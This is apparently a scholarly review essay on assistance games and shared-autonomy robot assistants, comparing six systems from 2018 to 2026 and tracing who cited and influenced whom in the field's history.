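An optimal pair of policies is of little use if the two sides can't find it. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a person and an assistant who learn to work together over $T$ rounds. In each round the person sees her current preference $\theta^{(t)}$ and acts. The assistant sees only her action, responds, and then observes the reward $r$, between 0 and 1, that both receive. Preferences may change from round to round, but not in reaction to what happened earlier. The researchers measure the shortfall, which they call assistance regret, against the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight:

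$$\alpha \max_{\pi_H, \pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H, \pi_A; \theta^{(t)}) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H^{(t)}, \pi_A^{(t)}; \theta^{(t)})$$

The factor $\alpha$ is the fraction of the best pair's reward that the learners have to match. Ananthakrishnan's group give efficient algorithms for both sides with $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$, or about 0.63. The regret grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, or as $\sqrt{T}$ if the two sides begin with a shared code that translates sequences of human actions into assistant policies. In either case the regret per round tends to zero, so if the best pair would average 0.8 points a round, the learners are guaranteed about 0.51 in the long run. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in every game unless two classes of computational problems, RP and NP, are equal, which few computer scientists expect.

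The limit comes from choosing both policies together. An assistant's policy is like a menu with one response for each human action, and the person picks the entry that best suits her preference. A new entry adds less when the menu already has good responses for most preferences. Mathematicians call this property submodularity, and for many problems that have it, $1 - 1/e$ is the best fraction of the optimum that efficient algorithms can guarantee. Trying every combination is impractical, because even ten possible preferences and five actions on each side give $5^{10} \times 5^5$ pairs of policies, or about 30 billion.

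This difficulty disappears when the human model is fixed, because the assistant can then learn the best response to each human action separately. In the same example, that means estimating 25 averages. The difficulty in this one-step setting therefore comes from the game formulation, and no hidden-goal planner would have faced it.

However, the guarantee requires a lot from the person. In the general algorithm, she works out policies for both players, follows her own, and changes plan rarely enough for the assistant to catch up. That is reasonable for two programs, or for software that coaches a user, but nobody steering a robot arm towards a cup will do it. Real users may settle into stable habits without calculating anything. The assistant can learn those habits, but that is the easy problem, in which the human is fixed.

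## What robot assistance systems do now

Most assistance systems built since 2018 treat the person as fixed, and some don't model the person at all. The comparison below covers six systems, from a 2018 drone copilot to a 2026 voice-directed robot arm. For each, it covers what the robot infers, what model of the person it uses, whether that model depends on the robot's current beliefs, whether the robot ever acts in order to learn, and what it takes from the assistance game. The model's dependence on the robot's beliefs matters most, because it separates a game from a hidden-goal MDP.

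The six papers are a selected sample from researchers centred on Berkeley, MIT and KU Leuven, so they show how particular systems work but not how common each approach is.

### Copilots that need no list of goals

Reddy, Dragan and Levine's *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) starts from Javdani's POMDP and drops most of its requirements. That model requires a designer to specify how the machine responds to commands, which goals are possible, and how a user with each goal behaves. The most general version of Reddy's copilot needs none of this. A neural network receives the sensor readings and the user's command, and learns by trial and error how much reward each action leads to. Part of the reward is programmed, such as a penalty for tilting. The rest is a signal at the end that indicates whether the landing succeeded.

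The copilot doesn't simply take the best action, because people steer badly when a machine keeps ignoring them. It permits every action whose value is close enough to the best:

$$Q(s,a) - Q_{\min} \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,(Q_{\max} - Q_{\min})$$

The copilot then carries out the permitted action most similar to the user's command. Suppose the best action is worth 10, the worst 0 and the user's 7. With $\alpha = 0.4$, any action worth at least 6 is permitted, so the copilot carries out the user's command. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the minimum is 8, so the copilot substitutes the most similar action worth at least that much.

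Twelve people tried the copilot in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. The copilot couldn't see the flags. Every participant landed successfully more often and crashed less often with the copilot than without it, and both effects were significant ($p < 0.0001$). The pairs also landed successfully more often than the copilot alone, but they crashed more often. Four people then flew a real quadrotor, which they had to land with its camera pointing at an object known only to them. The results were similar, but Reddy and colleagues call this evidence mainly anecdotal.

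The older method still performed better where its assumptions held. When the simulated pilot was competent but slow to react, a copilot that inferred the landing site by Bayes' rule outperformed one that received the raw commands. Reddy's group recommend using a user model whenever an approximately correct one exists.

The raw-command copilot also has no memory, so it can't combine evidence about the goal from several commands. Real users adapt to it while it trains, and the network learns from commands that already reflect this adaptation. But it doesn't represent the user as someone trying to tell it something. Reddy's group suggest that modelling the adaptation explicitly might improve training, and they do not cite the assistance game.

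Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, do cite it. They open with assistance games as the formal statement of the problem, then propose to avoid inferring the person's objective. Inference fails, they argue, when the person doesn't act as the model expects or the true goal isn't on the list. Their robot instead increases the person's empowerment, a measure of how much someone's actions can affect where things end up:

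$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(A_T \mid s)} I(A_T; S_T \mid s)$$

Here $A_T$ is a sequence of $T$ actions, $S_T$ is the state they lead to, and $I$ is the mutual information between the two. If the outcome of every action is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the person can reach in $T$ actions. Someone walled in on one square has an empowerment of $\log_2 1 = 0$. If the robot moves a block so that the person can reach eight squares, their empowerment rises to $\log_2 8 = 3$.

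Du's group tested this in a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person. The table gives the share of trials in which the person reached the goal, with the average number of steps in successful trials:

| Robot | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% (4.35 steps) | 100% (2.57 steps) |
| infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51 steps) | 55% (3.3 steps) |
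| infers the goal, with every square a candidate | 90% (4.35 steps) | 50% (2.27 steps) |
| increases empowerment | 100% (5.24 steps) | 100% (4.8 steps) |

Goal inference was faster when the list was short and correct. It failed when the robot put a block on the true goal. The person then stood next to the block and waited, but the robot learned nothing from this, and neither made progress. The failure seems partly due to the robot's user model, which didn't treat stopping beside a block as evidence about what was under it. A planner that used this evidence could have recovered.

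Du's group needed a faster computation for real users, so they simulated ten random continuations from each state and gave the copilot a bonus for variance in where the spacecraft ended up. Twenty people played 50 episodes of Lunar Lander with this copilot and 50 with one trained without the bonus. They landed successfully in 33 percent of episodes with the bonus and 17 percent without it ($p < 0.0001$). The bonus made the copilot steady the craft, which users found helpful, but too large a bonus made it hover and never land. Users rated control higher with the bonus (4.7 against 3.6 out of 7), but the difference wasn't significant after correction for the number of questions.

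In the game, Du and colleagues compared empowerment with a copilot like the one Reddy's group built, so the result doesn't show that empowerment beats Bayesian goal inference with real people. They also say that general empowerment isn't the best method where a robot can infer goals accurately.

### Setting a table for someone else

Researchers who kept explicit goals had to handle many more of them. *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) presents a helper for simulated apartments, where a person might be setting a table, loading a dishwasher or stocking a fridge. These tasks vary in which objects are used, how many there are and where they go, which gives 661 possible goals. Planning for each one at every step would be too slow.

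Their helper therefore keeps only 20 guesses about the person's goal at a time. A neural network, trained on 6,000 episodes of a planner doing chores alone, proposes likely goals from what has changed in the apartment. The helper then computes a plan for each goal and discards the guess if the person's next action isn't part of that plan. When no guesses are left, or after 15 steps, it draws 20 new ones. This method is a particle filter, which represents a belief with a set of samples instead of a probability for every possibility. Testing the guesses this way is a crude form of inverse planning, because an action either fits a goal or rules it out. One odd action can eliminate the true goal, but the network may propose it again later.

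To choose what to do, the helper scores each small result it could bring about, such as a plate on the kitchen table:

$$V(e) = p(e)\,\max(L_M - L_H,\, 0) - L_H - \text{disturbance}$$

Here $p(e)$ is the share of guesses in which the result is needed, and $L_M$ and $L_H$ are the numbers of steps the person and the helper would take to achieve it. The last term penalizes leaving the apartment further from its original state. As an example without that term, suppose the person needs plates in every guess, but on one table in half the guesses and on another table in the rest. Putting the plates on one of the tables then has a 0.5 probability of being needed. If it would take the person 36 steps and the helper 12, it is worth 0.5 × 24 − 12 = 0. Handing the plates to the person is useful whichever table is right. If that takes the helper 10 steps and the person would need 30 to fetch them, it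 is worth 20 − 10 = 10, so the helper hands them over.

Javdani's robot arm moved forward for the same reason when it couldn't tell whether the user wanted the cup or the canteen. NOPA's helper also watches before it acts, and it puts things back when it finds they aren't needed. It doesn't take any actions specifically to find out what the person wants.

Puig and colleagues tested NOPA on 100 tasks in two apartments that were not in the training data. A helper that knew the goal gave a speedup of 1.29, so the pair finished in about 44 percent of the steps the person needed alone. Among the methods that did not know the goal, NOPA came closest to that speedup, ahead of one that acted on the single most likely goal and one based on empowerment. The methods ranked in the same order in 40 trials with ten human participants. NOPA did not do significantly worse with people than with the planner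 ($p = 0.40$), although ten episodes could easily be too few to detect a difference.

The paper cites work by Hadfield-Menell's, Fern's and Javdani's groups together as earlier research on helping people whose goals must be inferred. It formulates the problem as a mixed-observability MDP, a POMDP in which part of the state is visible. It models the person as a planner who pursues a goal regardless of what the helper believes.

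### A person who plans for two

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* makes the clearest use of the assistance game in the sample. It defines the task for its system, CLIPS, as an assistance game with spoken instructions and a hidden goal added. The game's equilibria are intractable and may assume more strategic skill than people have, so the researchers fix a model of the human instead of solving for them. This turns the game into a POMDP, which they solve with the QMDP approximation.

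Their human model is richer than the earlier ones. The person works out a joint plan, with actions for herself and for the assistant, and follows her part with Boltzmann errors. At each step she may also say something about the plan. The model picks a few important actions from the plan, and a language model estimates how likely a person would be to express them in the words the assistant heard. The assistant multiplies this probability by the probability of her actions. Suppose two goals are equally likely at first, her actions have probabilities of 0.6 under the first goal and 0.3 under the second, and her request has probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1. Her actions or her request alone would raise the probability of the first goal to 0.67. Together they raise it to 0.8, since the products are 0.12 for the first goal and 0.03 for the second.

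This lets the assistant interpret vague requests. If someone has put three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives", it brings three of each. If someone asks for a red key when there are three, it picks the one that suits where she is going. When it can't tell which of two red doors she means, it opens the one that leads to more of the gems she might want.

CLIPS also avoids the loop that Javdani's group found with their joystick, by updating its inference only on what the person does and says. The joint plan includes the assistant's actions too, but if those counted as evidence, an assistant that had done nothing so far could conclude that the person had a goal that needed no help.

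The researchers wrote 30 problems in a grid of doors, keys and gems, and 25 in a simulated home. In the grid, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.55 from words alone and 0.31 from actions alone. The average can't reach 1 because some problems are ambiguous. One hundred people who judged the grid problems gave the true goal an average probability of 0.67, and their judgments correlated with those of CLIPS at 0.93. The other methods needed between 1.26 and 1.68 times as many steps to finish the tasks. These are good results for the inference, but a program stood in for the person being helped, and the human participants judged the problems without using the system.

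The person in CLIPS thinks about the assistant, but not about what it has understood. She speaks with a fixed probability at each step and mentions a random selection of the important actions, whether or not the assistant already knows her goal, so she is not a pedagogic human in the sense used in assistance games. The assistant never asks questions. The researchers leave that to future work and suggest planning over beliefs, an approach POMCoP used in 2012.

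### Learning how people steer

In 2025 a group at KU Leuven still used hindsight optimization as the method to beat. *Robot Trajectron V2* describes a system, RT-V2, that helps someone steer past obstacles with a noisy input such as a keyboard or a brain implant. It applies Bayes' rule to the movement the person intends, $i$, given the command $u$ and the surroundings $c$:

$$p(i \mid u, c) \propto p(u \mid i)\; p(i \mid c)$$

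The last factor is a neural network trained to predict the next movement from the path so far. It gives several possible movements, each with a probability, because people may pass an obstacle on either side. The factor $p(u \mid i)$ models the command as the intended movement plus random noise.

Trautman's vase shows what this achieves. Let −1 be a movement to the left of it and +1 a movement to the right, with 0 straight into it. The network rates both sides as equally likely, with a variance of 0.25 around each, and the user's command is 0.6. (All these numbers are invented.) The command is far more probable if the user means to go right, so the right-hand route gets a probability of about 0.99. RT-V2 then corrects the expected movement $\mu$ on that side towards the command:

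$$\tilde\mu = \mu + K\,(u - \mu), \qquad K = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \sigma_u^2}$$

If the noise variance $\sigma_u^2$ is also 0.25, then $K$ is 0.5 and the robot moves at 0.8, safely to the right. Equal blending with a planner that had chosen the left would have given −0.2, sending the robot almost straight at the vase. RT-V2 also samples possible paths and rejects those that would collide.

The network learned from a million simulated paths, which a motion planner produced because collecting that many from people was impractical. In a test without a user, the network reached a goal in 28 percent of rounds when trained only to imitate these paths. Adding reinforcement learning, in which the network practised in simulation and received rewards, raised this to 93 percent, and the collision check raised it to 100 percent.

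Twenty-six novices then steered a virtual robot with a keyboard, 20 times with each of three methods:

| | No assistance | Hindsight optimization with force fields | RT-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 94.6% | 94.2% | 97.3% |
| Collided | 5.4% | 5.8% | 0% |
| Ran out of moves | 0% | 0% | 2.7% |
| Participants who liked it best | 6 | 1 | 19 |

RT-V2 was also significantly faster than both alternatives. Users felt significantly more in control with it than with hindsight optimization ($p < 0.0001$), and the paper reports no significant difference in control between RT-V2 and steering unaided. This improves on the systems of 2015 and 2017, whose users gave up a sense of control for speed. Participants again complained that under hindsight optimization the robot seemed to have a mind of its own.

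The result is weaker evidence against the POMDP approach itself. The Leuven group's version summed three velocities: the user's command, a pull towards each goal weighted by its probability, and a push away from obstacles. Javdani's planner gives the first two when its cost function is simply distance. The third is an older obstacle-avoidance technique, and it made the robot bounce in narrow passages. But some of the trouble did come from the goal inference, because when users passed one possible goal on the way to another, the robot sometimes held them at the wrong one.

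RT-V2 occasionally did the same. In the 2.7 percent of trials that ran out of moves, it assigned too high a probability to a wrong target or prevented the user from taking another route. The researchers attribute these failures to the training data, which showed how a motion planner moves rather than how these users did.

RT-V2 showed a more serious weakness in tests with monkeys that steered through electrodes in the brain. With a fixed obstacle in the way, two monkeys reached the target in 71.5 percent of trials with RT-V2 and 42.0 percent without it. In a harder test, where the target jumped to a new place when one monkey was about halfway there, assistance lowered the success rate from 79.7 to 67.4 percent. By the time the monkey turned, RT-V2's confidence in the old target was often so high that it overrode the change. Baker's experiments had shown in 2009 that a model with one fixed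 goal poorly explains how people infer goals from movement, and an assistant trained on paths to a single target can have the same fault.

The paper calls its user model static because the model assumes that users' behaviour "does not change in response to assistance". It acknowledges that real users adapt. The remedies proposed in 2025 are to keep learning during use or to adapt the network to each user. The paper does not cite Hadfield-Menell's game.

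### Correcting a general-purpose robot model

*Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) moves much of the Leuven approach to a physical arm. The prior is now a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The user says what to do, and the arm starts doing it. This removes most of the guessing about which object the person wants, because a user who can speak doesn't have to indicate it with a joystick.

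The remaining uncertainty is mostly about whether the robot can carry out the task. Song's group use a model, π0.5, that succeeded in about 47 percent of tasks in an independent benchmark. They observe that it often identifies the task correctly and gets close, then fails when it has to grasp or release something. They ask the user to help at those moments and leave the model unchanged, because retraining it for assistance could narrow what it can do.

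A small detector uses the wrist camera image to estimate whether the gripper is about to touch something. If it is, and the model also plans to open or close the gripper, the arm signals the user to take over with the joystick. The user can also step in at any time. While the user operates the joystick, its command $u$ counts as a noisy measurement of the intended movement, as in RT-V2.

The vision-language-action model generates movements by starting from random numbers and gradually turning them into a plausible sequence, as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. Assistron adds a nudge towards the user's command at every stage. For a single joint it is

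$$g = \frac{1-t}{t} \cdot \frac{u - \hat a}{r_t^2 + \sigma_u^2}, \qquad r_t^2 = \frac{(1-t)^2}{(1-t)^2 + t^2}$$

where $\hat a$ is the model's current estimate of the finished movement. Halfway through, $r_t^2$ is 0.5. If the command exceeds the estimate by 0.2, the nudge is 0.33 when the designer sets the noise $\sigma_u^2$ to 0.1, but only 0.1 when it is 1.5. Control authority therefore depends on how noisy the designer assumes the joystick to be, much as it depended on the penalty weight $\lambda$ in Javdani's model.

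In the main test, people saw a photograph of a tidied table and had seven minutes to make a real table match it, by grasping, placing and inserting objects and operating movable parts. The robot didn't have the photograph. Song and colleagues report significantly higher success than with spoken instructions to the model alone, and significantly less mental and physical effort than with the joystick alone.

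Unlike most of the earlier systems, Assistron asks for human input. It asks when its predicted risk of a failed grasp crosses a threshold. It doesn't calculate whether the answer would be worth the user's time, which an assistant that solved its POMDP would do.

### The systems compared

| System | What it infers | Model of the person | Does the model depend on the robot's belief? | Does it act to gain information? | Use of the assistance game |
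|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues, 2018 | nothing explicitly; the network learns from commands | none in the most general version | no | not by design | not cited |
| Du and colleagues, 2020 | no goal; it estimates how much the person can affect | which moves are possible | no | no | cited as the problem, then avoided |
| Puig and colleagues, 2023 | a household goal | a planner with limited foresight | no | no; it watches and hedges | cited as earlier work |
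| CLIPS, 2024 | a goal and a joint plan | a Boltzmann planner who also gives instructions | no | no; left to future work | defines the problem; the solution fixes the human |
| *Robot Trajectron V2*, 2025 | the intended movement | a network trained on planned paths, plus noise | no | no | not cited |
| Song and colleagues, 2026 | the intended movement, given a spoken task | a general robot model, plus noise | no | it asks for help near contact, by a fixed rule | not part of the method |

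As the fourth column shows, none of these robots uses a model in which a person behaves differently because the robot is still uncertain, so none is pragmatic in the assistance-game sense. By this test, the assistance game has not changed how the sampled systems work.

CLIPS comes closest to a counterexample. It defines the problem as an assistance game and models the person as planning for both players. But it chooses actions by averaging over possible goals, as Fern's assistant did in 2007, with a better model of what the person says. AssistanceZero follows the same pattern on a larger scale. The 2026 algorithm by Lazarski and Fernández Fisac does depend on the two-player game, but they did not test it on a robot.

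Some robots outside this sample act to learn a goal, such as the one Ghose and colleagues described in September 2026. But a planner that treats the goal as hidden can also act to gain information, so these robots alone are not evidence for the assistance game.

Most of the changes between 2018 and 2026 came from machine learning. Neural networks replaced hand-written lists of goals and cost functions, and language models let robots use what people say. The reported limitations are mixed evidence for assistance games. CLIPS needs to ask questions, which calls for better POMDP planning. RT-V2 needs to follow users who change their habits, and a model that tracks those habits over time might be enough. A robot would need an assistance game only if users changed their behaviour to influence the robot's beliefs, and none of these studies measured whether they did.

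## Priority, shared authors and credit

None of the six assistance systems compared above needs a two-player game, so robotics might look the same today even if Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had not published theirs in 2016. This can't be tested, but papers from the time show what each group had read by then and who had worked with whom.

### What each group cited

In 2015, Javdani and colleagues cited most of the older work, including Dragan and Srinivasa's blending formalism, the two projects on computer-game sidekicks, and Fern and Tadepalli's 2010 paper, which they described as work from outside robotics. In their last paragraph, they said they hoped to account for user adaptation by "extending our model as a stochastic game".

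A stochastic game, also called a Markov game, is an MDP with more than one player, in which the next state and the payoffs depend on everyone's actions. A year later, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined their assistance game as a two-player Markov game with identical payoffs. Javdani's group had therefore named the right class of model without writing one down. With their existing costs, such a game would have been close to an assistance game in which $\theta$ stands for the cup or the canteen, because the robot's cost already included all of the user's cost. The payoffs would have differed slightly, since only the robot's cost penalised departures from the joystick command. The group's stated concern was that users adapt, and they did not discuss users teaching the robot. But a user who minimised nearly the same cost as the robot would still have had a reason to signal her goal.

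The 2016 paper has 26 references, including Fern's 2014 article and a 2010 paper, co-written by three of that article's four authors, on inferring the shared reward of several cooperating agents. It cites Dragan and Srinivasa's work on legible motion, but neither their blending formalism from the same year nor Javdani's POMDP. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sort earlier work into IRL, optimal teaching, and the principal–agent models of economics, in which an employer designs incentives for an employee with aims of their own. They discuss legible motion under teaching and call their own simulated teacher "analogous" to it, since both choose actions that make the right answer easier to infer. Joystick assistance doesn't clearly fit any of these groups.

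That may fully explain the gap. The authors must have known about the blending paper, because one of them wrote it, but they may have thought of shared control as a different subject or not noticed the resemblance.

### The people in common

These lines of work shared authors, so "independent rediscovery" describes them poorly. Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa developed the blending formalism together. Srinivasa then co-wrote Javdani's 2015 paper, and Dragan co-wrote the assistance game paper. Andrew Bagnell, the third author of Javdani's paper, had helped to develop maximum-entropy IRL, the algorithm that the simulated robot ran in the 2016 experiment.

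Still, the 2016 paper traces the game to IRL. Two of its other authors, Stuart Russell and Pieter Abbeel, had written early papers on IRL, and the introduction presents the game as a way to correct IRL's assumption that people act as if no robot were there. Dragan's earlier work shows that she knew shared autonomy well, but not that the game grew out of it.

### Users who adapt, without the game

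Srinivasa's group at Carnegie Mellon went on to study users who respond to the robot. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) address a weakness in Javdani's model, which treats the user's choice of goal as always right. Suppose a user steers the robot arm towards a bottle that is too heavy for it, and the robot has information that a second bottle would be better. The robot should keep steering towards the second bottle if she is willing to switch, and otherwise follow her choice, because people stop trusting a robot that ignores them.

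They call the user's willingness to switch her adaptability, $\alpha$. It is the probability that she changes to the goal the robot seems to be pursuing:

$$P(\text{new goal}) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{the robot's apparent goal} \\ 1-\alpha & \text{her present goal} \end{cases}$$

The robot keeps a belief about the user's adaptability, $\alpha$, as well as about the goal. In the experiment $\alpha$ could be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Suppose all five values are equally likely at first, the robot clearly heads right, and she clearly keeps steering left. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each value by $1-\alpha$ and renormalizes, so her expected adaptability falls from 0.5 to 0.25. A second refusal lowers it to 0.17. The robot received 11 points for the better bottle and 10 for the worse one, and lost 0.32 points for each step of open disagreement. Ignoring discounting, the robot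 therefore gains by insisting only if she gives way within three steps, which lose it 0.96 points in total.

Fifty-one people used the system. Each chose a bottle, and the experimenters then made the other one the better goal. With the adaptive robot, 9 of 16 participants ended up at the better bottle in their last trial. With a robot that assisted the user's inferred goal, as Javdani's did, 15 of 17 steered to their own choice every time. Participants trusted the adaptive robot more than one that always went to the better bottle ($p = 0.010$), and about as much as the one that assisted their inferred goal, with no significant difference between the two. But participants had little reason to care which bottle came first, so the share who switched probably overstates how readily people would give up a drink they wanted.

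This shared-autonomy robot had a model of a user who responds to assistance, which Javdani's group had wanted. The paper's authors thank Javdani for advice, and none of their 27 references is to the assistance game. They built on Javdani's POMDP and on their own 2016 model of a person who reacts only to the last few steps. That model draws on Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality and on game theorists' work on players with short memories. But the user follows a fixed rule for switching, so the planner still has to find only the robot's policy.

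### Failing on purpose

At the same conference in March 2017, Nikolaidis and Srinivasa presented a second model that is explicitly a game. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) gives the robot the true payoffs and the person a possibly mistaken idea of them. In its example, a robot and a person clear a table several times. The robot can't lift the farthest bottle because it is full of water, and the person has no reason to empty it until she has seen the robot fail.

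The robot has to decide whether to fail now so that the person can learn from it. In an invented example, reaching for the full bottle earns nothing until she has learned to empty it, and 10 points a round after that. She has a 0.5 probability of learning from each failure, and the robot can tell afterwards whether she did. A safer plan earns 4 points a round. With two rounds left, the safer plan earns 8, and failing first earns an average of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. With three rounds left, the safer plan earns 12, and failing first earns an average of 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 8 = 14. The robot should fail deliberately when three rounds remain, but not when only two do.

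Nikolaidis and colleagues prove that the robot can compute its best policy quickly if it can observe whether the person has learned. Otherwise the number of states grows as $3^m$, where $m$ is the number of robot actions. In an experiment with people, teams using the model did significantly better than teams whose robot assumed that the person would adapt completely.

This paper does cite the 2016 paper on the assistance game. It says that "the roles are reversed" in its own work, since the human learns the reward from the robot, and that nobody had yet tested the assistance game with people. It takes its mathematics instead from Stackelberg security games, in which a defender commits to a strategy first and an attacker responds. Nikolaidis was first author of both this paper and the shared-autonomy paper, so he probably left the assistance game out of the latter because he didn't need it,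 not because he hadn't heard of it. The references in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), an overview of his models, suggest that he also drew on his work with Julie Shah on cross-training, a method borrowed from the training of human teams.

The origins of two other models from 2016 are less clear. Nikolaidis and colleagues discuss a game by Li and co-authors, between a robot and a person pushing it, alongside the assistance game as a separate proposal. They also describe work by Sadigh and co-authors in which a human driver gives a best response to whatever a nearby autonomous car does, so the car can plan for its influence on the driver. They do not say whether Sadigh's group drew on the assistance game. Dragan also co-wrote Sadigh's paper, so it would be poor evidence of an independent origin either way.

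### Robotics without the 2016 paper

Robots that plan for users who adapt would almost certainly have appeared without the assistance game, because Nikolaidis's did, with no visible influence from it. The same is true of robots that act in order to inform people.

A game in which the user and the robot both optimise, and only the user knows the goal, seems likely too, though less so. The parts were in print, and Javdani's group had announced something close to it, but a hope in a closing paragraph is weak evidence. Srinivasa's group chose a fixed rule over a joint solution when they modelled adaptation in shared autonomy, which is some evidence against it. But the assistance game already existed by then, so they may have had less reason to build their own.

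Even if roboticists had built such a game, they might have applied it only to handling objects such as cups and bottles, because the questions about off switches and misstated objectives came from safety researchers. This would have made little difference to assistive arms. None of the recent systems plans for a user who teaches the robot, so the arms of 2026 would probably run much the same software.

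### Who gets the credit now

Recent papers on assistance games give Fern fairly generous credit. Laidlaw and colleagues write that Fern's and Hadfield-Menell's groups both introduced assistance games, under different names. Emmons and colleagues say that assistance games are based on both models. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac name only cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as the original form, but cite Fern's article beside it each time they introduce the idea. In one of those places they describe a two-player collaboration, and so credit Fern's group with the one feature its model left out.

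Like the 2016 paper, all three papers cite Fern's 2014 journal article, but none mentions the 2007 conference version when citing it. Readers who go by the citation dates will think the two models appeared two years apart rather than nine.

Shared autonomy does less well. This table shows which of the earlier works each paper cites:

| Paper | Fern's group | Policy blending (2013) | Javdani's POMDP (2015) | Assistance game (2016) |
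|---|---|---|---|---|
| Javdani and colleagues, 2015 | yes | yes | – | not yet published |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016 | yes | no | no | – |
| Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2017 (shared autonomy) | no | yes | yes | no |
| Laidlaw and colleagues, 2025 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026 | yes | no | no | yes |

The omission in the last row is a little odd, because Lazarski and Fernández Fisac extend the QMDP approximation to two players. They fairly credit it to a 1995 paper by Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling, but don't tell readers that Javdani's group had used it to help people with a robot arm.

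Laidlaw and colleagues cite both shared-autonomy papers as earlier examples of small assistance games, which they describe as having around ten or fewer possible rewards, small two-dimensional grids, and unrealistic goals such as collecting lemons. The small number of rewards fits Javdani's experiment, which had three objects on a table, but the grids and unrealistic goals don't, since his participants moved a real arm to pick up real objects. The blending formalism is neither a game nor a POMDP. Dragan helped write that formalism and is also an author of the 2025 paper, so at least one of the formalism's creators was content with the new label, though a single line in a literature review is weak evidence of what she thinks about its history.

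The term "assistance game" has also become looser. Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains AI systems on people's ratings of their output. Emmons and colleagues write that RLHF can be seen as a way of solving assistance games. Russell is an author of both papers. If the term can cover both a 2013 formula for mixing a user's command with a robot's own plan and the standard training method for chatbots, readers can infer little from the label about where the methods came from.

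### Rediscovery, extension or renaming

The record best supports calling the 2016 paper an extension of Fern's model. The authors discuss that model, say what they change, and prove results that depend on the change. Renaming fairly describes what happened later, when researchers applied the term "assistance game" to work from 2013 and 2015 that did not use it. Rediscovery remains possible only in the weak sense that the authors may have worked the game out from IRL and come across Fern's model afterwards. Their reference list can't rule this out, because it doesn't show whether they had read about the model before they had the idea.

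It would help to ask Hadfield-Menell when he first read Fern's work, Dragan whether she had joystick-controlled robot arms in mind, and Javdani what became of his stochastic game. Dated drafts or emails would be better evidence, because people tend to remember events from ten years ago as neater than they were.

Someone could also sort the robotics papers that cite the 2016 paper by what they take from it. Some will cite it as motivation, some for contrast, as Nikolaidis and colleagues do, and some because they use its joint solution. If most of them could cite Fern instead without changing their method, renaming would better describe the 2016 paper's effect on robotics, whatever its authors intended.

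The most telling evidence of a new practice would be adoption by groups with no tie to Berkeley. The 2026 algorithm doesn't qualify, because Fernández Fisac, one of its authors, had already written about pragmatic robots with Hadfield-Menell and Dragan. CLIPS and the advice-giving assistant by De Peuter and Kaski come closer, since neither shares an author with the 2016 paper, but both keep a fixed model of the person. An unconnected laboratory would have to build a robot arm that models its user as steering differently depending on the robot's current beliefs, and find that this arm works better for the user.
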